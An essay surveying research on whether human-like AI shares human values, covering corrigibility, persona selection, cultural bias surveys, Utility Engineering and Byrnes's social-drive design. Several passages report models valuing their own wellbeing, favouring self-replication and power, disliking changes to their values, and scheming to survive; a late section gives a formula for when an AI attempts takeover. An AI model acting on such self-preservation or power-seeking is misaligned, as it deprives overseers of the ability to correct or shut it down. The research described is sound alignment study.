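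A human ruler and her subject also developed their values from nearly the same genes and perhaps in the same culture. Her goals therefore already contain a lot of information about his, and she doesn't have to learn his values from a list. This is the best reason to treat humans differently from an AI that engineers have to instruct, and it would also apply to a functionally human machine raised among people. Nobody knows whether the shared information is enough.

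In the same model, a less capable agent can do people some good even if its goal contains very little information about what they want. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. How an agent searches for high scores also matters, not just how much it searches. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of getting better answers from a language model. Training the model to seek high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, can produce enormous scores with no real improvement. Picking the highest-scoring of *n* candidate answers avoids the most severe form of this problem for a broad class of error distributions, because the score can grow only as a power of log *n*.

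### Would reflection bring people together?

People could have different values now and still be safe rulers for one another if further thought led them all to the same ones. A similar hope underlies Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Carlsmith calls the idea that people's values would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He accepts that people have similar bodies, genes and ways of learning, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to produce convergence.

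Calling the claim "undefended" is a little harsh, since the evolutionary argument for common mental machinery gives it some support. But people with the same machinery can still reach different conclusions about what matters most. The utilitarians have reflected more than most people, and that reflection has moved them further apart on the largest questions.

Selfishness and partiality are another obstacle, since most people who favour their own family or friends see nothing wrong with it. Carlsmith regards it as one more convenient hypothesis that people will satisfy these wants as they get richer. He adds that if limited wants make a person safe, engineers could try to give AI systems limited wants too.

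People may not need complete convergence. In the example of the ruler's million plans, a correlation of 0.5 gives the subject an expected rating of 2.43. If reflection raised the correlation to 0.9, his expected rating would rise to 4.38, and the remaining disagreement would make little difference to him. Partial convergence would help much less if the disagreements were heavy-tailed or the ruler wanted everything for herself.

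### From shared values to a balance of power

Carlsmith draws a different lesson, that much of the danger from AI comes from the prospect of any single agent gaining total control. Before AI, people with different values could live together peacefully partly because of shared norms, but also because of courts, elections, armies and the fact that no individual could defeat everyone else. Few people know what their neighbours would do with absolute power, and they don't need to know, because society is arranged to stop anyone from having it.

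A difference in power can matter a great deal even between an actress and her exact copy. When they are evenly matched, both would rather split their food equally than fight over it. If one had a 99% chance of winning, she would fight, even though neither woman's character had changed.

Values still matter when power is balanced. Carlsmith imagines a world with many AI systems, where one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks. They might trade peacefully with each other, but this would do little for humans, who might not survive if they had nothing to offer and couldn't defend themselves. He concludes that agents who care about good outcomes have to keep some of the power, though they don't need to rule everyone else.

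He also notes that most people, like the AI systems he worries about, would not willingly let others correct or shut them down. A functionally human machine that became powerful enough would therefore pose much the same problem as a human dictator. That might be better than a machine devoted to making paperclips, but most people would not want to rely on it.

### Are future humans any different?

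The economist Robin Hanson has criticised people who worry about AI for treating AI systems as outsiders and for wanting too much control over the values of the future. In Carlsmith's account, Hanson compares AI systems to future generations of humans, who will also have values different from ours and will also end up running the world. Hanson asks why people who can accept that should object to being succeeded by machines.

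Human values change quickly. Since Australia's first World Values Survey, Australians' views on divorce have shifted by about half the present gap between Australia and Pakistan. Someone who believed that any small difference in values would ruin the future should have been alarmed by that shift.

The best reason to worry more about an AI's different values than about a future generation's is that generations take over gradually and no single member takes everything. Parents overlap with their children for decades, influence what they come to care about and usually receive some care from them in old age. An older Australian may dislike newer attitudes to divorce, but she can still vote, own a house and live by her own views. A superintelligent AI might gain control within the lifetime of people who had no such protection. This argument depends on how quickly power shifts and how widely it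 is shared, so it leaves open how people should feel about values that drift a long way over many generations.

Another common answer is that descendants inherit human nature and AI systems do not. This argument has some force for machines with alien goals but hardly any for a functionally human machine with a human upbringing, which would have the same drives as a grandchild and might have learned its values from the same family. Hanson's comparison would be a good one if the machine had no more power than a grandchild.

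### Is it bad for you when other people are born?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the reasoning proves too much. He accepted that someone will fare badly if every powerful agent is indifferent to them, but said many people seem to believe the stronger claim that each additional powerful agent with different values makes them worse off. If humans have different values, this claim implies that population growth is bad for the people already alive. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He saw no more reason to fear a world of 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AI systems, unless the AI systems were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or inclined to unite against humans.

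His explanation was that more people produce more inventions and more trade. If the population grows tenfold and total output grows thirtyfold, an average person's share of the world's income falls by 90%, but their actual income triples. This is good for someone who mostly wants a long and comfortable life. It is less good for someone who cares about what finally happens to the galaxies, because they have a smaller say in that decision and the resources would still have been there later.

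Another commenter replied that Carlsmith's argument concerns what happens when one agent can push its values to the extreme. In ordinary life, people's interests overlap a great deal, and almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. People also care about each other's wishes to some extent, and a society of complete psychopaths would be a catastrophe. The first commenter thought that people get along mainly out of self-interest. Even a psychopath, he said, gains from trade and from laws against fraud, and will usually obey those laws for fear of getting caught.

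That fear lasts only while other people can catch and punish him. The population objection therefore refutes the claim that any newcomer with different values is a threat, but it offers little reassurance about a newcomer stronger than everyone else combined.

It also assumes that newcomers differ from one another, as babies do. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is evenly divided over whether to ban alcohol. If 100 newcomers arrive with the same range of opinions as the residents, the vote is still tied, at 550 to 550. If the newcomers are instead 100 copies of one woman who supports the ban, it passes by 600 to 500. The copies might quarrel over who gets the best flat, but they would vote the same way on a question that does not concern any of them in particular.

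## Do language models trained on human writing have human values, and whose?

A popular chatbot is more like those 100 copies of one woman than like 100 ordinary newcomers. Its developer trains one model, and millions of people talk to it. If its answers lean one way on a question such as banning alcohol, they may lean that way in most of those conversations, so it matters whose values the model has learned, if anyone's.

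Language models are also the closest existing test of whether a machine that acts like a person shares human values, but they are a weak test because they mainly match people's words, while a functionally human AI would match their inner workings. A language model has never been hungry or had a childhood, and nobody has given it the drive behind compassion. If models share our values, then writing can pass values on, but we still wouldn't know whether a human-like brain design would produce them. A machine with human drives and a human upbringing might share our values even if language models don't.

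### Can a system predict people without becoming like them?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of mostly human text. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this makes the model human-like. They imagine an excellent actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each will say. Learning to predict them doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Anyone who kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore keep her sober.

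People often predict what someone else will do by becoming a little like that person. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a friend can let himself feel some anger and notice what he wants to do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works only because he and Alice have the same kind of brain. A language model starts out with nothing like a human mind to use as a template, so they expect it to find other ways to predict people. Even if a model were trained only on kind remarks, they would expect it to give a moving performance of kindness without being kind.

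Drunkenness is an unusually favorable example for their argument because it impairs thinking. Caring about honesty wouldn't impair the actress's thinking in the same way. But a language model has to predict liars as well as honest people, and slave owners as well as abolitionists, so it can't hold all their values as its own. Whatever values it learns from the text must belong to the characters it can portray.

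Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from much the same observation and reach a more favorable conclusion. They compare a language model to an author. In one example, Linda asks David for a reference without knowing he wants the same job. To continue the story, the model has to track what each of them wants. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing goals to the underlying network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader attributes goals to David.

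Their best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly wide effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. On the persona view, the training made it more likely that the Assistant was a character who would sabotage code, and such a character might well be malicious in other ways. The wider malice doesn't appear when the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, since a character who writes it is then only following instructions. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

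Researchers have also found that some patterns of activity inside the network appear when a model reads about people being secretive or sarcastic. Injecting those patterns makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic too, so the model seems to represent the Assistant with the same concepts it uses for people. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", as a human would. But the characters a model can play also include machines from fiction. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have encouraged that goal, but the goal is common in stories about dangerous AI.

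These results show that human concepts influence how models extend their training to new situations, but they don't show that the resulting behavior is human-like. A programmer who leaves a security hole in his code doesn't usually start wanting to rule the world. Carlsmith calls this effect weird and in some respects not especially human-like, though clearly marked by human ideas about character. He also showed his audience the reasoning of an OpenAI model that kept repeating "they parted illusions" while considering whether to cheat on a task. He thinks it is reasonable to see an alien mind in this, but says that anyone who does should also weigh the contrary evidence that developers have not found it very hard to make models behave like decent human assistants.

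The two sides disagree most about whether anything besides the Assistant character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In the first, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the second, the network runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. They are unsure how close the truth is to the second. Surveys of a model's values can't settle this, because they record the Assistant's answers, which could be the same in both cases.

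### Which people do models' answers resemble?

For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the percentage of people in each country who had chosen it. They scored the similarity from 0, if the two sets of figures didn't overlap at all, to 1, if they were identical. On average across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

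The model had learned mostly from English text, and most of the people who rated its answers during training were North American. Even when asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, it did not give answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. In Russian, its answers still resembled Americans' answers more than Russians'. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) likewise warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model can communicate well in a language without representing the culture of its speakers.

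Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five of OpenAI's models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of national values. They asked the models the ten questions behind the map, such as whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad. For all but the oldest model, they averaged the answers over different wordings of the instructions. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards the self-expression side of the map.

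Each model was instructed to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. A model that did this accurately would have landed near the middle of the map. GPT-4o apparently either wrongly represented the average human as Finnish or gave the Assistant's own views despite the instruction.

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this brought the answers closer to those of real people for 71% of the 107 countries and territories and reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, though the effect varied widely.

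| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance with no country named | Distance when told to answer as someone from there |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's default answers resembled those of the average Finn, but they stopped doing so when it was asked to answer as a Finn. It can evidently change its answers a great deal on request, so the values it expresses by default are a small part of what it has learned about people.

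More recent studies compare models made in different countries. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models consistently put values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured values such as harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot and also found distinct cultural outlooks. But *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate official Chinese texts, cites contrary work in which models did not divide neatly by country, and how developers had trained a model to behave mattered more than the developers' nationality.

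These findings are compatible if developers in the same country often, but not always, train their models in similar ways. The effect of each stage of training is less clear. Tao and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made GPT-3.5's values more secular, but Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of this training made little difference to whose opinions their model resembled.

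The country whose average values are closest to a model's describes that model's values only loosely. Human values vary more within countries than between them, so many Finns are further from the Finnish average than GPT-4o is.

### One answer where a nation gives many

Those comparisons can hide a large difference in how much opinions vary. One question in Durmus and colleagues' study asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The last column of the table counts everyone who did not choose the economy as giving the same answer.

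| | Chose a strong economy | Chance that two answers picked at random differ |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.35% | 3% |
| United States | 41.2% | 48% |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 50% |
| Russia | 83.08% | 28% |

The model gave the more popular American answer but showed almost none of the disagreement among Americans. Naming a country in the prompt didn't solve this. When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model gave a stereotyped answer that didn't reflect how divided Russians are. About 31% of Russians think sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable and 42% think it is acceptable, but the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" only 0.5%. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

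Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human ratings tend to spread their probability over fewer answers than models trained only to predict text. So some of the disagreement missing from the Assistant's answers may have been present in the model before its developers settled on one Assistant.

A model that gives much the same answer every time is like a single person in that respect, but it is a poor substitute for a population. Someone who asks 20 neighbours about democracy and the economy will hear arguments for both, but someone who asks the same chatbot 20 times may hear the same side every time.

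### Do a model's choices form consistent preferences?

Survey answers don't necessarily reflect a set of values, since someone could choose them by tossing a coin. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore tested whether models' choices were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave 23 models many pairs of these descriptions and asked which state they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

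They summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome *x* an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>))

where Φ gives the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If *x* is one point better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

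This description fitted larger models better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a painting and a painting to a parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the utilities from activity inside the networks, so the preferences do not seem to be just a summary of the answers.

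Larger models had preferences more similar to one another's, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. Most of the models they tested also had similar political preferences, to the left of centre in American terms. People with overlapping upbringings still disagree about politics, so in this respect the models are more like clones produced by giving every machine the same settings.

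The most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's utility for saving *N* lives in each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If *a* is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth as many American lives as

*e*<sup>(*b*<sub>Japan</sub> − *b*<sub>US</sub>)/*a*</sup>

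This equals ten when the difference between the two *b*'s is 2.3 times *a*. The rate therefore depends on both how much the model favours Japan and how much weight it gives to the number of lives. If all variances are again 0.5 and *a* is 1, a model with a rate of ten would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. If *a* is 0.1, so that the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, it would have the same rate but choose the Japanese life only 59% of the time. The first model would have a strong national prejudice. The second would have a slight one, but would also give too little weight to large numbers of lives. Both faults are worrying, and the exchange rate alone does not distinguish them.

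A model's preferences can also be consistent within one set of questions but change when the format changes. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a study in which one model's scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions shifted markedly with the language of the questions. It also cites warnings that a scale designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Mazeika and colleagues varied the order of the options and checked their results in other ways, but the 500 text descriptions were still of imaginary events, and the models' answers affected no one.

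### Do models want things for themselves?

Measured by the same method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues call this a degree of selfishness. As with the Japanese lives, the exact rate depends partly on how much the model's choices change with quantity.

The researchers also scored outcomes by how much each would help an AI spread copies of itself or of similar systems. Most models preferred the higher-scoring outcomes to some extent, and for a few the correlation between preference and score was above 0.5. Models also tended to like outcomes that gave an AI power without force. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave an AI power through force, though there were exceptions.

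Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models judge changes to their own values. A model might greatly prefer curing a disease to building a stadium, and slightly prefer a blue car to a red one. The researchers described futures in which such preferences had flipped, and measured how much the model liked each future. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike futures that reversed its strongest preferences. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models are less willing to accept correction, but say it does not show that present models actively resist it.

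This preference need not be selfish. A doctor would rather lose her taste for blue cars than her wish to cure people, partly because her patients would suffer if she stopped caring. A model could object to a change in its values for a similar reason, even if it did not care what happened to itself.

Some of the apparently selfish answers that language models give may be borrowed from people. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum some months later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, which also describes how people discount the future. People have reason to want money sooner when they have rent to pay. GPT-4o has no bills, so its impatience most likely comes from the writing of people who do. A wish to go on existing could have the same source, since nearly everyone whose writing the model learned from had that wish.

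A wish that a model learned from human writing can still cause trouble if the model acts on it. Carlsmith said in December 2025 that researchers had seen some scheming, in which an AI deceives its developers about its aims, and that some of it seemed to involve valuing survival for its own sake. He had not seen a model reason that it should take over because its values were alien to humanity's, though he said this could change within months. To find out how strongly a model would act on a wish to survive, researchers would have to put it in situations where protecting itself would hinder its task or harm its users, because its choices between imaginary outcomes cannot show this.

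### What does "I" refer to in a language model?

A wish to survive is a wish about oneself, so its effects depend on what the model takes itself to be. A person's nerves lead to one body, so in ordinary life it is clear what "I" refers to. A language model has no such body. The same weights, the numbers adjusted in training, can run on thousands of computers at once, and a chatbot's "I" could refer to any of several things.

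| What "I" refers to | What would end it | Two conversations at the same time are |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Deleting every copy of them | One speaker in two places |
| One conversation | Ending that conversation for good | Two speakers, like the actress and her copy |
| The character the model usually plays | Training the model to play someone else | One character appearing twice |

A model that identified with a conversation might mind very much if the user closed it, while one that identified with its weights might not. Identical characters in two conversations could also compete for the same computer, each wanting its own conversation to continue.

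Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation thread and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity, and draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series in which people's office selves and home selves share no memories.

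The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion people seem to talk to when they use a chatbot is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, and even within one model, different messages may activate different parts of the network. He thinks only the written record continues through the conversation, and compares this to one doctor taking over from another with only the patient's notes to go on.

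Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of the same model are more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, it would be natural to say that one mind had continued. This reply doesn't cover conversations that move between different models, so they also argue more generally that the character arises in the conversation, as the user and the model each try to anticipate the other, rather than inside any one model. The character can therefore survive a change of model.

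Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it gives efficient and reliable predictions that nothing simpler can match. They test this view on a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Although an onlooker could predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want, the two players' minds explain everything that the characters' minds would, so there is no need to suppose that the characters have minds too. The volleyball that a castaway talks to in the film *Cast Away* has no mind either, because the castaway's mind explains the whole exchange.

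Keeling and Street think it is plausible that, when a user talks with a chatbot, the character's beliefs and desires explain something that the user's mind and the network's workings cannot explain as efficiently. They take no position on whether characters are conscious.

Their conclusion depends on whether the network has goals of its own, which is also the unsettled question in the dispute over the mask. If it does, and merely plays the Assistant, a chatbot is like Roberta playing the queen. The character would then not be a separate mind, and users would need to know what the player wanted. If nothing behind the Assistant has goals, the only goals are the character's.

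### Do models choose what they say they prefer?

People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with what they do in real life. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models, which may arrive at their answers very differently. Mazeika and colleagues found signs of a mismatch in GPT-4o, which may deny valuing people in some countries more than others when asked directly, although its choices between pairs of outcomes imply that it does.

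They also compared those choices with answers in the models' own words. One question asked which painting a model would save from a fire in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities partly predict answers outside the test that produced them. These answers are still only statements, and a model might act differently if it had to make the choice.

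The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a simpler kind of instability in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025). He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in separate conversations. They chose the octopus 37 times out of 40. He then started new conversations by asking for their second-favourite animal, and they chose the octopus 11 times out of 12. When he next asked for their favourite in those same conversations, they usually chose crows or ravens.

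This may explain why models can be so consistent in Mazeika and colleagues' test and so unreliable here. Once a model has called the octopus its second favourite animal, it has to name a different favourite to avoid contradicting itself, even if that conflicts with what it says in other conversations. If its preference between octopuses and crows depends on the order of two questions, we can infer little from it about what the model would choose in a third situation.

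The models were also wrong about their own choices. Schwitzgebel asked those that had put the octopus second whether they would have chosen it if he had asked for their favourite first, and all of them answered no or probably not. When asked how often they would name the octopus as their favourite, ChatGPT and Grok answered never or almost never, although both had done so ten times out of ten. People also misjudge their own behaviour, but they can draw on memories of their lives, while a model in a new conversation usually has no record of what it chose in the others.

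Schwitzgebel considers whether Chalmers's view could excuse the models. If each conversation creates a new speaker, perhaps asking for a second favourite animal creates one who really does like crows best. He replies that this speaker should have told him that if he had asked the other question first, it would never have existed and a different speaker would have said it liked octopuses best.

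## What would make a human-like AI safe for people whose aims differ from its own?

An AI that worked like a human would probably have steadier wants than a chatbot whose favourite animal depends on the order of two questions. It would want some things for itself and others for those it regarded as its own kind. People whose aims conflicted with its own would need some reason to expect it to treat them decently.

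The builders of a human-like AI could leave out the drives that make people cruel, or copy a person they already trust. They could also try to make the AI accept correction whatever its other aims, or rely on the laws and bargains that let people with different aims live together. They could combine these approaches, but each has a weakness.

### Keeping the kinder drives

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that researchers have worked out how the human cortex learns and built a machine that learns the same way. The machine is clever, but it lies and cheats whenever that brings it reward. Its programmers can write anything into its reward function, the part of the code that serves as its innate drives, and they ask him what to write.

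Byrnes starts from the premise that human drives sometimes lead to compassion and honesty. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines can too, and if people can't, there is little hope anyway. This shows only that the right human-like machine would be good enough. Byrnes himself says that some humans are helping while others are making the problem worse.

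Byrnes concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward, the drive behind compassion, makes a friend's happiness pleasant to think about and their suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend is thinking about you. A woman gets Sympathy Reward when her brother is enjoying a concert, and Approval Reward when he is enjoying her cake and thinking how well she bakes. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Byrnes believes both responses reverse when the other person is an enemy.

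| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

A very simple version of this would be

reward = *f* × *e*

where *e* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If the programmers allowed only positive values of *f*, the machine would have nothing from the bottom row. Byrnes isn't worried that it would then fail to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for the victims would be reason enough. He is less sure that a machine with no spite could understand spiteful people, because we seem to understand an emotion partly by briefly feeling it ourselves. The machine might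 need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Byrnes would also leave out bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst, and he sees no use for lust or play. His machine would share only part of our architecture, so it would not be functionally identical to a human.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous. A powerful machine that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because in people it develops into pride, self-image, and respect for norms and for other people's wishes. A proud host wants her guests to enjoy the party, but she doesn't drug them to ensure that they do. If the machine took similar pride in respecting people's wishes, it could treat them well without sharing their aims.

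### What could go wrong with borrowed drives

The machine might care about the wrong beings. Learning extends sympathy beyond the inborn person detectors in different ways in different people, so some care about the feelings of flies and others don't. Byrnes fears a machine that is as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or one that spends resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears. He would tune the machine's detectors to people and let animals benefit from people's concern for them.

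That may not be enough, because what a person learns can override the detectors. People often stop noticing someone's suffering because it is unpleasant to notice. A machine whose work regularly hurt people would have the same motive to stop thinking about them.

Another worry is that people behave decently only when they might otherwise get caught. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. He thinks he is more scrupulous than average about honesty, yet when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent machine could think of lies that nobody would detect, so this kind of shame wouldn't restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it.

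But Byrnes also noticed that he dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. He hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about what others think of him. Some people similarly try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes concludes that motives like these can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

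Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could come to take pride in knowing about wine. Bob's friends might admire wine experts, so he learns about wine to win their approval. Or Bob might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. If a machine learned honesty in the first way, it might learn only to seem honest, since seeming honest is what wins approval. Byrnes prefers the second way, so he would make the machine dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, and he hopes it would then come to take pride in telling people the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed like this.

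One man's introspection is weak evidence about a superintelligence, and Byrnes admits that the mechanism looks convoluted and that he is unsure about some of its details. The mechanism also protects honesty better than it protects other people's interests, since someone can be honest about wanting your land.

Finally, the machine's wants about outcomes might gradually crowd out its respect for norms. Suppose it wants everyone to be in chemical bliss but also wants to follow society's rules. It could obey every rule while slowly changing people's attitudes until the rules permitted what it wanted. Byrnes replies that a machine with foresight would notice this happening and, if it took pride in respecting people, would disapprove.

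He adds that very weak sympathy would have no effect and extremely strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should do good without taking over. That is plausible, but nobody knows the right strength, and it could change as the machine learned more or gained power, so a strength that worked in the laboratory could later fail.

Because of these doubts, Byrnes would have the machine advise people rather than put it in charge of anything. It would study the dangers of superintelligence and explain the options, as a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" who doesn't just tell people what they want to hear. He calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail, partly because people might ignore good advice.

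### Copying someone trustworthy

If nobody understands human drives well enough to edit them, engineers could copy a person whose character they already know. The kidney donors who care almost as much about acquaintances as about friends would be obvious candidates. An emulation of one of them would have the donor's kindness even if nobody knew what produces it.

Byrnes reports that people in his field sometimes suggest using an early AI to develop brain emulation, but he doubts this could happen quickly enough. The AI might have to invent tiny machines to enter a living brain and map trillions of synapses, and getting the emulation to run without altering the person's character would take more work. His own plan is more limited. He would select one aspect of his temperament to give the machine, the drive to understand things and share them. He wonders whether this is narcissistic, and says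 that in other respects he has "plenty of issues, just like anyone".

Engineers could also choose whom the machine admires. Byrnes points out that this would be easier than with teenagers, whose parents often can't stop them from admiring bad people. But a machine that learned to want a good person's approval might work harder at pleasing that person than at becoming the kind of machine they would approve of.

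The main objection to copying a trusted person is that power might change the copy. The donors showed their kindness as ordinary citizens, whereas an emulation might be able to think faster than anyone and make thousands of copies of itself. Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". But Lee's government held some opponents for years without trial, and he had far less power than a superintelligence would.

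How much this matters depends on how well people's ordinary behaviour predicts how they would use great power. Suppose engineers choose the kindest of 1,000 candidates, and both current kindness and conduct in power follow bell curves.

| Correlation between kindness now and conduct in power | Expected conduct of the person chosen, in standard deviations above average | Chance that they would behave worse than average |
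|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | almost none |

In all three cases, choosing carefully is much better than copying someone at random. But a 15% chance of a worse-than-average ruler would be alarming if nobody could remove that ruler. Also, no one knows the true correlation for power on this scale.

Supporters of emulation could reply that engineers can test an emulation in ways that nobody can test a politician. They could put it in a simulated world, let it believe that it ruled there, see what it did, and repeat the test with many copies. This would tell them more than references from friends, but an intelligent emulation might suspect a test and behave well until it had real power. It would also be strange to choose someone for their kindness and then deceive them, and perhaps delete the copies that failed.

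Even an incorruptible emulation could have aims that other people reject. Generosity makes a person more willing to consider what others want, but it doesn't make them agree with others. Someone who would give a kidney to any stranger may also believe that the state should ban alcohol, or that the best future is one in which nobody is alive to suffer.

### Following instructions instead of sharing values

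The fragility of value is a reason to worry about any ruler whose values are slightly wrong. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), replies that engineers should not try to build a ruler. He adopts Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI and a corrigible one. People would have to trust a sovereign AI's values completely, because it would shape the future without accepting correction. A corrigible AI can have flawed values, as long as it follows instructions safely and lets people change it or shut it down.

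Carlsmith thinks a sovereign AI would probably take over the world even if its values were perfect, because it could do more good that way than by leaving quarrelsome humans in charge. He wants to prevent all takeovers, including benevolent ones.

A machine that wanted to minimise lying might tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow. A machine with a rule against lying would consider only whether its next action was a lie, and would refuse to tell one even if it foresaw telling five later as a result. Carlsmith thinks instruction-following should work like that rule, so that the machine would obey an order to shut down even though it could follow no more instructions afterwards.

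People will still want machines that can pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith hopes that a machine could do this purely because its instructions required it, without itself wanting the money, just as a virtuous person might work hard to save children because virtue requires it.

Whether a machine tries to seize power depends, in Carlsmith's framework, on four motives: its satisfaction with the best safe option, its aversion to the means of seizing power, its fear of failure and its ambition for what power would bring. In a rough formula, it will try if

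*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *I* > *S*

where *p* is its chance of success, *G* is what it would gain from power, *L* is what it would lose by failing, *I* is its aversion to the means and *S* is the value of the safe option. If *G* is 100, *L* is 50, *I* is 20 and *S* is 10, it will try when its chance of success is above 53%. If *I* is 95, it won't try even if success is certain.

According to the formula, engineers can prevent a takeover without giving the machine human aims, either by restricting what it can do, which keeps *p* low, or by strengthening its aversion to the means. If *p* is close to 1, fear of failure hardly matters, and only the machine's aversion and its satisfaction can deter it.

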